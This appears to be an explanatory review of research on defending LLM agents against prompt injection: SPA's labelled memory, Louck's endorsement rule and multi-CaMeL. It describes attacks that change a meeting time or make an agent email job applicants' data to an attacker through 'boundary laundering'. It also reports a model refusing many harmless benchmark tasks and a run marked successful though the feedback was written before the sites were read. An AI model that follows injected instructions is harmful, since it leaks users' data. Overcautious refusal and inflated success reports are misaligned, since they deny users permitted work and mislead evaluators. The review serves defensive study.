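*SPA*, from August 2026, describes an agent, also called SPA, that keeps labels on data between requests. For each request, its planner writes one complete plan before any tool runs and never sees a tool result. A plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display something, branch, and loop. The language has no arithmetic or user-defined functions, so code can determine which values each step depends on.

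When a request succeeds, SPA saves each result from a tool or quarantined model in three parts:

| Part | For Ben's answer | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The text of the answer, including the injection | The program that runs the plan |
| Label | Untrusted and private | The check on later plans |
| Description | The data format, what the result is, why the agent fetched it, and which request produced it | The planner |

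The planner writes its part of the description before the tool runs, so the injection cannot get into that part. A week later, the planner sees only that a stored result holds Ben's free times. It can plan to retrieve the result, have a quarantined model extract a time, and then book the meeting. Retrieving the result restores its original label.

Before running the plan, code goes through it step by step and joins the labels of everything each step depends on. A step inside a branch or loop also takes on the label of the condition that controls it. Each tool has a maximum secrecy level and a minimum trust level for its inputs. If any call violates either limit, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't let the planner retry, since repeated attempts might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes. If output to the user contains forbidden items, SPA blanks them out and shows the rest.

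The plan language also blocks the trick Garby and colleagues used to get past CaMeL's tracking, in which a program changes a variable only if a secret condition holds. An SPA plan cannot reassign a variable, and a variable set inside a branch does not exist outside it.

*SPA* sets out these rules and the checking algorithm but does not prove noninterference or any other theorem about them. The protection also depends on the developer setting the right limits for each tool.

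Under those limits, SPA rejects the plan for Maya's request if the booking tool requires trusted input, even when Ben's answer is genuine. If the tool accepts untrusted input, the plan runs, and the injection can change the time of the meeting but cannot add an email to the plan. However, SPA sets one trust requirement for the whole tool, so a policy that accepts an untrusted time also accepts an untrusted invitee. Maya can avoid the problem by reading the answer and stating the time herself, because SPA trusts values in her request.

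### What SPA's checks cost

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so it cannot test memory. *SPA* therefore introduces AgentDojo-MQ, which splits the 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, where later requests need earlier results. The table gives results with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Completion rates are for runs without attacks.

| Version of SPA | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDojo-MQ: tasks completed | AgentDojo-MQ: attacks succeeding |
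|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values; no label checks | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees descriptions only; no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees descriptions only; label checks on | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding stored values from the planner reduced utility by only 3.4 percentage points. Label checks reduced it by 24 points on AgentDojo and 27 on AgentDojo-MQ, mostly because plans passed untrusted results to tools that required trusted input. All the baselines are versions of SPA, so without an ordinary agent, CaMeL or FIDES for comparison, the results measure the effect of the checks but not the effect of using SPA itself.

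With label checks on, later plans that needed a result stored by an earlier request retrieved it from memory 90% of the time.

The attack figures are weak evidence about delayed attacks. Even the version that shows stored text to the planner let through only 0.6% of attacks, so the defence had almost nothing left to prevent. *SPA* acknowledges that AgentDojo's attack text was not written to stay in memory and take effect later. The full version's 0.2% represents two runs, and in both SPA had rejected the plan before it ran.

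An optional mode also hides the descriptions of installed tools to defend against tool poisoning. The planner works with tools that a model invents from the request, and a later stage matches them to real ones. Matching failed in about three quarters of runs. With label checks on, this mode completed under 10% of tasks on either benchmark.

SPA has no way to endorse stored data. Louck proposes letting an untrusted value from memory drive a consequential action if two independent trusted sources confirm the value, or if the user approves that exact action once. For a payment, the sources might be a company's supplier register and the bank. Across eight models, no attack that tried to trigger such an action succeeded, and the system allowed every legitimate action that two sources had confirmed. Legitimate actions without that confirmation needed the user's approval. Probably no second source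 can confirm when Ben is free, so Maya would have to approve the booking.

A model checker verified Louck's rule for a system with three stored items and at most two sessions. His extension to any number of items and sessions relies partly on a manual argument. Both results assume that the system correctly records where each item came from.

### How one agent's answer becomes another's instruction

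Peters-Gill and colleagues built an attack on three agents that each ran CaMeL: an orchestrator that delegates work, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the orchestrator to message Julie on Slack with a summary of all job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent returned the text in a variable, which the orchestrator's planner never read. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent's planner treated the whole sentence as its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

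They also prove that if agents can put tool results into their requests to each other, any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source has some request for which untrusted text shapes a plan. The proof does not imply that every request is vulnerable. Running CaMeL separately in each agent still stops attacks that need to hijack the first agent that reads the injection.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. Maya's agent could ask Ben's agent to book the meeting like this:

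```
ask_bens_agent(
    message="Book a meeting with Maya at the time in 'slot'.",
    variables={"slot": slot})
```

The planner in Ben's agent reads the message but not the value of `slot`, which the planner's program fetches only at run time. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool result, so text from a calendar or database can be sent only as a variable. Variables keep their CaMeL labels when they pass between agents, so the receiving agent can apply policies about where a value came from and who may read it.

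Multi-CaMeL extends control-flow integrity to the whole group, so untrusted data cannot add a call to any agent's program. The guarantee applies only to agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests from a single parent. Multi-CaMeL protects the values passed to tools only if the developer adds policies, and Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without any. It also has the same gap in tracking as CaMeL, so the interpreter might accept a message that depends on untrusted data through a branch the program skipped.

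### Results for multi-CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured utility on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment. One example task is to find which sensors on a chiller could reveal an overheating compressor. An orchestrator delegates work to four specialist agents, and a language model judges the result. They left out 29 of the 141 tasks because the data needed for them did not exist.

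To test attacks, they created MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each AgentDojo suite among two to four agents under an orchestrator. The Workspace suite, for example, has separate agents for email, calendar and files. Undefended agents completed about 68% of tasks on average in both AgentDojo and MultiAgentDojo, so dividing the tools did not make the tasks harder overall.

CaMeL's planner needs to know the format of each tool's results in advance, but neither benchmark's tool descriptions specified it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found they had to add return formats to all the descriptions before CaMeL or multi-CaMeL achieved reasonable utility. They regard this as documentation that a developer writes once for each tool. The completion rates below, in percent, are for runs with the added formats and without attacks. "Separate" means that each agent runs CaMeL on its own.

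| Model | AssetOpsBench: undefended | Separate | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: undefended | Separate | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |
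| Average | 79.5 | 57.9 | 54.7 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 35.5 |

Most of the loss in utility comes from using CaMeL at all. Multi-CaMeL lowers scores by a further 3 points on AssetOpsBench and almost 9 on MultiAgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this additional loss modest, which is fair for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but less so for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost another 13 and 16 points on MultiAgentDojo. Claude Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91% with no defense and 84% under either form of CaMeL.

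On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents, ranging from none with GPT-5.5 to 36.1% with GPT-4.1. Separate CaMeL reduced the average to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. Only about nine attacks in 4,745 runs got past separate CaMeL, all of them through boundary laundering. The benchmark probably understates the benefit of multi-CaMeL because its attack text was not written to pass from one agent to another. An attacker who knew about this weakness could target it.

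Most failed tasks under either form of CaMeL needed an action that became apparent only after a tool returned its result. In other failed tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The parent agent, which had fixed its program in advance, used the substitute data without detecting the change.

A run can also be reported as successful when its result is poor. In one run published by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the user wanted to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. Multi-CaMeL defeated the injection on the sites, and the paper describes the task as completed. But the planner had written the feedback, including praise for Dora's "clean design", before any agent opened either site.

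### Maya's agent under both designs

Multi-CaMeL keeps the injection in Ben's calendar away from both planners while Maya's agent handles a single request. Her agent's question contains only trusted text, Ben's answer comes back in a variable, and any time taken from that answer goes to Ben's agent in another variable. The answer can still contain a false time or times for the wrong week.

The design does not cover storing the answer for later use. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that an agent's history may contain untrusted text and should not enter its context in a later call. If Maya's agent saved the answer in an ordinary memory system, its planner could read the injection a week later as a trusted note. The planner could then write the attacker's instruction into a message itself, and the interpreter could not trace the instruction to a tool result.

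SPA's storage would prevent this by hiding the answer from the planner and restoring its label. But SPA has no separate channel for sending data to another agent. If the tool that contacts Ben's agent requires trusted input, Maya's agent cannot send the remembered time. If the tool accepts untrusted input, the injection can reach Ben's planner as part of a request. Combining SPA's storage with multi-CaMeL's messages would address both problems in principle. However, *SPA* tested only single agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues tested only agents without memory between requests.

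Even the combination would not fully suit this case, because Ben's agent works for Ben. Multi-CaMeL has each agent treat its parent as its user, so Maya's agent could tell Ben's to cancel all his meetings. Ben's agent would need its own policy on what colleagues may request. Every agent must also run Multi-CaMeL's interpreter. If another company ran Ben's agent, Maya's agent could not verify the labels on the answer it received and would have to treat the whole answer as untrusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave agents that communicate as equals, or share memory, to future work.
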